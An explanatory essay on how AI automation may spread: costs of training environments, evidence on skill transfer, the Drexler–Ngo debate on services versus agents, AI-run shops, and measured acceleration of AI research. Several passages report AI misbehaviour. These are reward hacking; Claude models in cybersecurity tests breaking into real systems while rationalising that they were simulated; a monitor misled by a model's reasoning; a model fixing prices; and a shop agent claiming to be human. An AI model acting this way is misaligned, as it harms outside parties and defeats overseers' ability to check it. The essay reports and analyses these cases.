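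Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI. They found that laboratories had started with mathematics and programming and were moving into office work such as expense reports and customer records. Most exercises cost between $200 and $2,000 to make. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, when a model earns a high grade without doing the work. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix.

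Computation adds to the price of an exercise. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that within a year a model would write about 500,000 tokens in one attempt. With 64 attempts at $15 per million tokens, the computation costs $480 each time developers use the exercise, or $2,400 if they use it in five training runs.

At these prices, teaching a model one more task, such as handling expense reports, would cost roughly $4.7 million if it took one $300,000 environment and 1,000 exercises, each costing $2,000 to make and $2,400 to run. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 at around $19 billion, about 4,000 times as much. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 18,797 work tasks in the Department of Labor's catalogue. Even teaching all of them separately at this price would cost about $88 billion.

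Many of those tasks require physical work, and some would need far more than 1,000 exercises. But judging by this estimate, money alone would not keep automation slow, even if learning one task never helped a model with another. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble finding people to supervise the experts and check the exercises. If that shortage is the main limit, automation will come first to work that people can grade reliably.

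### Mechanize's plan for software engineering

Mechanize builds training environments and sells them to AI laboratories. Its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, and it began with software engineering. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) propose training models first on data from professional engineers, so that they succeed at least some of the time, and then having them practise in environments that include much more of the job.

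They think the environments of 2025 were far too poor for this, and compare training in them to learning the profession without internet access or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two other people. Grading is also difficult. An automatic test can show that a program runs, but it is much harder to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the engineer understood a customer who wasn't sure what she wanted. They therefore think software engineering may be among both the first white-collar jobs to be automated and the last. AI would soon write most of the code, while people would still decide what to build and coordinate with other teams.

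Erdil and colleagues admit that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that do well at the exercises they practised and poorly elsewhere, which they attribute to the training data. Earlier language models also needed separate training for each use, until OpenAI trained GPT-3 on so much varied text that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that reinforcement learning will produce the same ability once models practise in thousands of different environments. They estimate that this will take exercises equal to about 10,000 years of human work, compared with about six years for the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1 model.

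Nobody could write enough training exercises by hand, so one proposal is *replication training*. The model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to build a copy, and a grader checks whether the two behave identically. There is plenty of software to copy. Proponents concede that writing thorough tests is still laborious, and that a model trained this way might be bad at management and open-ended planning.

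In Barnett's 2023 example, adapting a model to each new task was cheap after one large cost. The Mechanize plan adds a second large cost, for practice, that is also shared across tasks and comes before adaptation becomes cheap. Mechanize profits if laboratories believe this, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

### What Microsoft learned from Echoverse

In 2026, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft built the twelve training environments described in *Echoverse*. Ten were working imitations of applications such as email, online banking, health records and holiday lettings. The other two each trained a single skill, either choosing dates or setting search filters. Each application had its own database, so the grader could check whether a booking existed instead of relying on the model's account of what it had done.

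A large model, GPT-5.4, worked through the exercises, and the researchers kept the 21,009 attempts that passed. They trained a small model, with nine billion parameters, to imitate those attempts. Imitation alone raised its average success rate from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning in five of the environments raised the small model's score on unseen exercises from 58.8% to 68.0%.

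Training in poor environments could do harm. The researchers compared two kinds of training exercises for two real websites: short, self-contained ones and deeper ones, in which early actions affected what was possible later. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the short exercises lowered the model's success rate from 80% to 75%, while the deeper ones raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the short exercises left the rate at 48%, while the deeper ones raised it to 65%. Pandya and colleagues suggest that easy exercises let the model pick up bad habits, such as repeating an action that does nothing. The experiment shows that bad training can be worse than none, but it covered only two sites, with a few dozen tasks on each, which is too few to establish how often this happens.

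A model also learns less well from a faulty environment. In the holiday-letting application, the guest-count control was faulty, so some correct bookings could never register. After two rounds of repairs to the application, its exercises and its grader, a model trained there scored 38.5% instead of 16.2%. Finding such faults is therefore part of the cost of automating each new task.

### How far one lesson carries over

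If skills transfer well between tasks, developers can train a model on a sample of the world's work and it will be able to do much of the rest without being trained on it. Test scores are consistent with such transfer but don't establish it. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in AI models' scores on twelve tests. Four of the tests imitate paid work or work with tools, and these did not form a separate group. Newer models tend to be better at everything, but their developers also train them on more of everything, so scores would rise together even if developers taught each skill separately.

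Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can teach one thing and test another. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in one of four simulated settings (an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a box-pushing puzzle) and tested it in the other three. When the model had already been trained on demonstrations, this further training lowered its success in all twelve combinations of training and test setting. Training in the household cut success in the laboratory from 18% to 10%, although the two settings call for similar actions. Training on the abstract puzzle reduced laboratory success by less, so realism wasn't what mattered most. Transfer was better after training in settings that had more information to sort through and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, usually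 helped too.

Other results are more favourable. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) describes how the data company Surge AI trained a much larger model in a single simulated customer-support department. The model's success rate on new exercises in that department rose from 25% to 37%, and its scores on three outside tests rose by between 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Surge sells training environments, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. In the Echoverse experiment, practice with date pickers alone raised success with unfamiliar search filters from 63% to 82%. The model trained on all twelve environments also improved on real websites, though only by about three to five points when it used a browser service that avoids blocks on automated visitors.

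Researchers disagree about whether practice on programming improves a model's other skills. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that large-scale practice on programming also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other tool use. But in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), practice on programming and search alone did not improve results on three tests of general tool use, while practice on a wide variety of artificial exercises improved them greatly. Variety also mattered in the Echoverse experiment, where further examples from the same environments stopped helping on real websites after about 6,400 demonstrations, but adding new environments still helped.

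Pretraining may explain part of the pattern. According to the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), further training in mathematics, programming and science transfers well because pretraining data covers those fields heavily, while training in thinly covered fields such as abstract logic transfers little. A company's private procedures are, almost by definition, thinly covered too.

These results make it unlikely that developers must teach every task separately or that a few lessons will cover them all. One well-made environment can help with a family of related tasks. This most closely matches the version of the worked example in which tasks become worth automating in groups.

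Customers can get a single general model, as Barnett expected, even when its developer used separate training for different subjects. To make the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained expert models for mathematics, programming, tool use and instruction following, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

Teaching a model each task separately is also getting cheaper. AI agents built many of the programming exercises used to train *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. One agent chose a project and designed an exercise, another set up the environment, several attempted the exercise, and others inspected and repaired it. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement from this stage of training to better exercises and environments, and none to new algorithms.

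Most jobs still have no good public measure of whether a model needs separate training to do them. Mercor, which sells training data, found that the 29 public tests in its index covered only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the US catalogue.

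## Whether task systems turn into general agents

The same general model can translate a letter and stop, or run a business for months and decide along the way what needs doing. Drexler expected people to get most of the value of AI from bounded tasks like the translation. His critics think competition will eventually merge separate AI services into agents with broad goals. If they are right, gradual automation still leads to advanced AI, but it ends in something close to the single powerful agent that Drexler told readers not to take for granted.

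### Ngo's premises and Drexler's replies

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, a service might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents and replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

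Ngo noted that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals and learn by acting in the world. He argued that developers who train AI systems to act in simulated worlds may get something similar. Drexler agreed that such training might be necessary, but he denied that human-like skills bring human-like goals. He argued that developers could take skills that a system learned through free exploration and use them in another system with a bounded task. He did see a special risk in skills for dealing with people. For example, developers had trained the chatbot XiaoIce partly to make conversations last as long as possible, and it was already very good at this.

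Ngo also argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and he couldn't see how one service could form that impression while another did the writing. He accepts that an advanced system might still have parts, but he thinks people aren't clever enough to design the best ones, so a system that learns its own internal divisions will beat one whose divisions people have specified. Drexler thinks the divisions lie in the work itself, and that a single system would reproduce them internally, where nobody could see them. Both may be right, but that would count against Drexler's model, because much of the reason for having separate services is that people can inspect what passes between them.

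Ngo expects developers to merge services that need the same abilities and to favour systems that pick up new tasks quickly. The merging has largely happened, in the form of general models. He adds that researchers will be biased towards agents anyway, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Drexler concedes that many people dream of building such agents.

The most important premise concerns the people who use AI. Suppose one AI system gives a company's chief executive advice that she can't improve on, and another carries it out better than her staff could. The company then has no reason to keep her. Without her, the two systems in effect become one that makes and carries out decisions, and its owners may give it an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other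 threats.

Drexler nevertheless expects leaders to stay in charge, because handing over strategy would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits. They could keep up with fast-moving events by approving in advance a strategy that allows very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He makes an exception for leaders who are forced out, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. This exception is a large one for companies, because shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, and they have a motive to do so if Ngo's premise is right.

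Even if every service is bounded, an overseer has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo thinks it would need broad knowledge and superhuman planning, and would have to run for very long periods to carry out its plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which raises again the question of whether a divided system can compete with an undivided one.

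Ngo expects unified agents to overtake services in the long run because the agents will be more efficient internally and put more effort into improving themselves. He doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to prevent this. Drexler replies that if services come first, people will already have very capable advisers and security systems when dangerous agents appear. This head start helps only if people use it for defence.

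### Why buyers might prefer agents to tools

Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, as a *tool* that calculates which action would best meet some criterion and shows the result to a person. An agent would carry out that action itself. Since only this last step differs, turning a tool into an agent may take little work.

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that customers will pay for that last step. People ask for directions because they want to arrive. Besides, a person who must approve every action becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is a manager's review, and AI speeds up the other nine:

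| Speed of the AI's part | Total time | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 10 hours | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 hours | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 hours | 92% |

Dropping the review would save one hour in ten at first. By the end, it would make the whole job about twelve times as fast, and a company might accept somewhat worse work in return.

Reviewers can also stop being useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

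Drexler distinguishes people who take part in every step from people who guide or monitor the work from outside. For example, a manager who inspects a tenth of the finished jobs doesn't delay the work, but she will find some mistakes only after they have done harm.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking. A system that can act can choose what to look up, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. Medical researchers who check results as they come in have similar freedom, and can often stop a trial early. An agent can also match any tool by doing nothing except answer questions, but Gwern adds that it must have learned when to do nothing, which is a demanding condition.

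*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training makes AI systems more like agents, because systems that get better at solving hard problems tend to become more persistent. It also notes that laboratories build agents deliberately because customers want them.

These are strong reasons to expect AI that acts without asking, but weaker reasons to expect AI with broad goals. A share-trading program acts thousands of times a day without asking, but its task is still narrow. For the goals to broaden, someone has to decide to hand over the whole business, as in Ngo's example of the chief executive.

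### A shop that runs itself

This might happen in a small company. Suppose a shopkeeper buys separate AI services to choose stock, set prices, place orders and keep the books. She reviews 40 of their decisions a week, at six minutes each, which costs her $200 if her time is worth $50 an hour. She catches two mistakes a week that would have cost $60 each, so she would be $80 a week better off if she stopped checking.

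Suppose her checks also prevent one disastrous order a year, which would have cost $5,200, or $100 a week. Checking everything is worth $20 a week more than it costs. But if only five decisions a week are big enough to be disastrous, she can check just those for $25 a week, for a net gain of $75. She will probably hand over the small decisions and keep the large ones. As the services improve, she can raise the limit above which they must ask her.

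She also has reasons to merge the services:

| | Effect of splitting the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Loss | The pricing service has no record of yesterday's complaints |
| Long plans | Loss | No service is responsible for preparing for Christmas |
| Coordination | Loss | One service orders ice cream while another is selling it off |
| Checks | Gain | The bookkeeping service can catch a bad order |
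| Clear limits | Gain | The pricing service has no power to sign a lease |

Keeping task systems separate costs a shopkeeper money every week, while the benefits matter mainly when something goes wrong. After a good year, she may therefore merge too many of them. If she connects them all and gives them the single instruction to make a profit, she has built a small version of the system that worried Ngo.

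In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic, the model had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and had to "generate profits". It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

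The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the model into selling them goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A later version made a profit, which The Decoder attributes to better software and "more bureaucracy", but customers could still manipulate it and it still made legal errors. The role of bureaucracy gives Drexler's view some support, since the single agent did better once it had some of the procedures of a divided organisation.

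The experiment soon grew. Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026) describes a San Francisco store where an agent called Luna has a budget and a company card and is responsible for products, prices and purchasing, while people do the physical work. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that there were also AI-run cafés by June. Andon Labs set up these businesses to see what would happen, so they show that someone can give an agent a broad commercial goal and a company card, but not that competition forces anyone to.

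### Automation without a mind

Some researchers think no amount of task automation will produce a real agent. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, divides AI into automation, assistance and autonomy. Autonomous systems would set their own goals and adapt to situations nobody foresaw. Chollet argues in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy* that existing AI only puts human skills into software. He compares it to a cartoon character, which can be very lifelike but performs only the scenes someone planned. His main example was the driverless car. When he wrote, companies had spent about $100 billion over ten years, and their cars could handle only a controlled subset of driving situations.

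Christopher Kanan, who runs an AI laboratory, distinguishes economic automation from human-like minds in *Retiring "AGI"* and denies that the first will lead to the second. He writes that language models have no desires, don't keep learning from experience and can't tell what they don't know, and that they act only because people write the software that lets them. He thinks a human-like mind would need a different design, which he expects by the mid-2030s.

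If advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all paid tasks, much of this makes no difference. A shopkeeping agent only has to order the right stock, whether or not it wants a profit. It can also be dangerous without having desires, since it can pursue a goal that its owner typed in. Kanan himself warns about software bugs and excessive permissions.

But some jobs require the missing abilities. An event planner whose ballroom floods has to adapt to something nobody planned for, and a good manager learns from one year to the next. Here Chollet and Kanan are making predictions about tasks, which can be tested against evidence. Kanan doubted that economic automation could invent new science. That doubt is harder to sustain now that AI models have produced new results in mathematics, as they were doing by late 2026. Still, founding a new field of research takes more than solving a problem in an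 old one. Kanan also notes that few people do such work, so AI could fail at it and still do nearly everything else.

Kanan has a better argument against Ngo and Gwern. He expects many companies to keep preferring tools with limited permissions and auditable records, just as they need spreadsheets as well as employees. This is a prediction about buyers, and it could hold even if agents become extremely capable.

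### Do assigned tasks keep agents within bounds?

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were general models working as agents, alone or in teams. Gwern was right that agents would win customers, and Ngo was right that developers would combine many abilities in one system. Drexler can still point out that most agents work on tasks that someone assigns them, so an important question is whether an assigned task limits what an agent does.

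In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found that the models did not pursue any goal beyond the exercise, work with other agents, or try to hide what they had done.

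The models kept to their task but did real harm in pursuing it, which Anthropic calls recklessness. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. In the most serious incident, the model kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had assumed it was allowed to attack a real company, and it attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

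Drexler had argued that optimising a system for a bounded task makes it safer, provided that the system is also penalised for side effects and resource use. He thought AI services would naturally meet these conditions. The exercises had a bounded goal, but their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. A task can therefore limit an agent's goal without limiting its methods.

The incidents also bear on Drexler's proposal to have AI systems check one another, because they show that a checker is much less useful if it relies on the account given by the system it is checking. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

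The conditions were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack computers and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards in its customers' versions. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also mentions a business test in which another model, Claude Fable 5, reasoned its way to fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. That test is much closer to what might go wrong when a model runs a shop with instructions to make a profit.

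Newer models did better in a simulated version of one exercise. The model from the most serious incident took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two of its successors. Anthropic also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them for stopping, which is one way to teach an agent when to do nothing. Researchers trained a version of the same model with a wider range of such exercises and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released.

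## When the automated tasks include AI research

An agent that can work at a computer for hours can also do AI research. This research accounts for a small share of wages. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development, and AI is only one field of research. But while automating an event planner's paperwork only saves her employer some wages, automating AI research produces better AI, which makes every remaining task cheaper to automate, including the rest of AI research.

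### The research loop

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to handle expense reports better. A researcher suspects that the training exercises are too easy, so she designs an experiment to compare them with harder ones. An engineer writes the code, and the experiment runs for two days on the laboratory's processors. The researcher then judges whether the difference in results could be due to chance. If the harder exercises help, the laboratory uses them to train the next model. That model will probably be better at coding and analysis too, so the next round of research takes less of the researcher's and engineer's time.

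Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI has become good at some of the steps that connect the two. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve fifteen months later.

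### How much partial automation helps

If machines do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the earlier example of a ten-hour job with one hour of human review, *f* is 0.9, so machines that do their part 100 times as fast make the whole job only about nine times as fast.

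| Share automated (*f*) | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 100 | Limit, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With *s* = 100, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than five. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research with only modest gains in speed, then speed up abruptly as it automates the last tasks. Whole economies can have the same kind of bottleneck.

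The formula also helps to interpret a figure from Anthropic. According to Kwa (2026), the company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A reader of Kwa's note argued that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each experiment still needs as much thought as before, then even if coding became instantaneous, the number of experiments, and the amount of code with it, could only double. So either coding took up much more than half the time, or AI sped up the thinking too, or people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but he added that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

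### The supply of computing power

The formula includes only working time, but experiments also need processors. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still waits two days for a two-day experiment. Her laboratory can shorten the wait by buying more processors, or choose its experiments better so that it needs fewer, but the formula includes neither option. It also leaves out the tendency of discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

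How much computing power matters depends on how well extra labour can substitute for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour *L* and computing power *C* matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If computing power stays fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour.

Epoch AI suspects that labour is a worse substitute for computing power than this. It points to an estimate for American manufacturing, where the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and capital is 0.7. An elasticity of 1 corresponds to Cotra's model, and at 0 extra labour would be useless without extra processors. The table applies both values to AI research, giving labour and computing power equal weight and keeping the number of processors fixed:

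| Research labour | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 times |

With the lower elasticity, a lab whose AI improves its own algorithms would soon have to wait for new chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but it considers runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips unlikely because most of the economy has bottlenecks of this kind.

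### Research first, or the wider economy first?

Many people in the industry expect laboratories to automate AI research first and everything else soon afterwards. The scenario *AI 2027* says that within a year of fully automating coding, AI could be vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task (cited in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). Gradual automation would then end suddenly, because automated researchers in a data centre would work out how to do the remaining tasks when employers had hardly begun to adapt.

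Epoch AI disagrees about both the value of automated research and the order of events. American labour productivity grew 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that public and private research together account for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. It attributes the rest to better management, learning on the job and, above all, more capital per worker. Companies also capture little of the benefit of their research, since others can copy it. Epoch AI therefore expects most of the value of AI to come from ordinary work. These figures could understate research because its benefits spread so widely, but Epoch AI calculates that even if research caused all growth in *total factor productivity* (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain), a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

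We can infer little from this about which work companies will automate first. An AI laboratory may well start with its own research, even if ordinary office work is worth far more, because that research improves everything the laboratory will sell later.

Epoch AI argues that research requires too many different abilities to be fully automated early. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judged that only six need only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all this, it should also be able to do most routine jobs, so the public would live through several waves of job losses before research accelerated. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, where the experiments are computer programs.

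Tom Reed accepts that laboratories may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work, laboratories have descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Training a model on these descriptions is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help, because the relevant data doesn't exist. Programming is an exception, since the code is the work itself.

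Simulated practice has limits too, according to Reed, because a laboratory can't reliably grade work that it doesn't understand. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. In business, the data may depend on what customers will want, which nobody knows until there is a product to buy. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the work they are meant to measure. Reed's title refers to this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to make it good at most jobs.

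An automated laboratory might invent a way for AI to learn on the job, as people do, and then deploy that AI to learn everything else. Reed doubts that the laboratory could tell a good method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But AI companies can do research and deploy AI at the same time. They already have customers, and better research would let them learn more from each one. Skills also carry over between tasks to some extent, as the experiments with training environments showed. Reed gives good reasons to expect delays outside programming and mathematics, but his argument doesn't establish how long they would last.

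### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much the loop has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation from the company.

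METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is an index that combines many test scores, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

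METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

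Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The published data also have a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, a pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method later.

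METR's findings partly allow for this, since METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A new training method would raise the pace once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. One year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart.

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons roughly as follows:

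1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. Computation did not speed up, so algorithms must have. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
2. In her model, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, because the processors available for experiments have not kept up.
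3. Discoveries get harder, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. That is far above an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a little later. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that people still do at their old speed took no more than a tenth of the original time. Such a speed-up fits METR's finding about autonomy only if the most important parts of training take little time, or if AI makes people much faster at them.

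Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not milder ones that appear later. The two elasticities in the table above lead to the same conclusion. With ten times the labour, research output is 3.2 or 2.4 times as high, a difference that would be hard to detect from outside. With a thousand times the labour, one output is seven times the other.

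### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

AI could ease a shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. The tested model described each experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carried it out, and the model then read the report and decided what to do next. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The eight tasks included choosing training data and adapting existing models.

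Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. If that expert needed 20 processor hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. They tested 20 models, most of them six times on every task.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, so they were reaching good results much sooner. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computation they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

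The tasks had a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop is consistent with Reed's argument, but with only four tasks it was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had known how their work would be scored. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result could be due to chance. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

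None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that the models were less original than people. A limit of forty processor hours may favour combining known methods.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. The estimated probability that better choice of experiments could by itself set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast in a laboratory's largest experiments as in tasks that fit on one processor.

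## What economic models say happens as the last tasks are automated

Faster AI research would enable machines to do the last paid tasks sooner, but it wouldn't determine what people then earn. Economists study this question with the *task model*, in which making anything takes many different tasks and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less.

Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, at a cost of $2 each. A machine that rents for $30 an hour and checks 60 invoices an hour costs 50 cents per invoice, so the firm uses the machine. Where clerks earn $4 an hour, checking an invoice by hand costs only 40 cents, so the firm keeps the clerk. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models growth based on this kind of choice. In the model, only countries with high productivity, and therefore high wages, adopt the labour-saving machines,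 which widens their lead.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects on the demand for workers. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* illustrates them with a company that makes shirts. If robots take over the knitting, the knitters lose that work. This *displacement effect* always lowers labour's share of the income from shirts, though the company may still hire more people overall, because cheaper shirts sell better and somebody has to design and market them. The *reinstatement effect* comes from new tasks that people do better than machines, such as answering customers on social media. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that American employment grew slowly in the three decades before their study because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

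New tasks may not protect people from automation forever. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat new tasks as new combinations of very small old ones. For example, writing prompts for a language model was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If that is right, people keep a new task only as long as machines can't do at least one of its components.

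### Ten tasks and ten workers

Automation can raise wages until almost all tasks are automated. Suppose a product sells for $200 and takes ten tasks of one hour each, so ten workers make one unit an hour. Machines then take over the tasks one by one at negligible cost. For simplicity, the price stays the same and the workers receive all the revenue.

| Tasks left to people | Hours of work per unit | Units ten workers make in an hour | Pay per hour |
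|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | $20 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | $40 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | $100 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | $200 |

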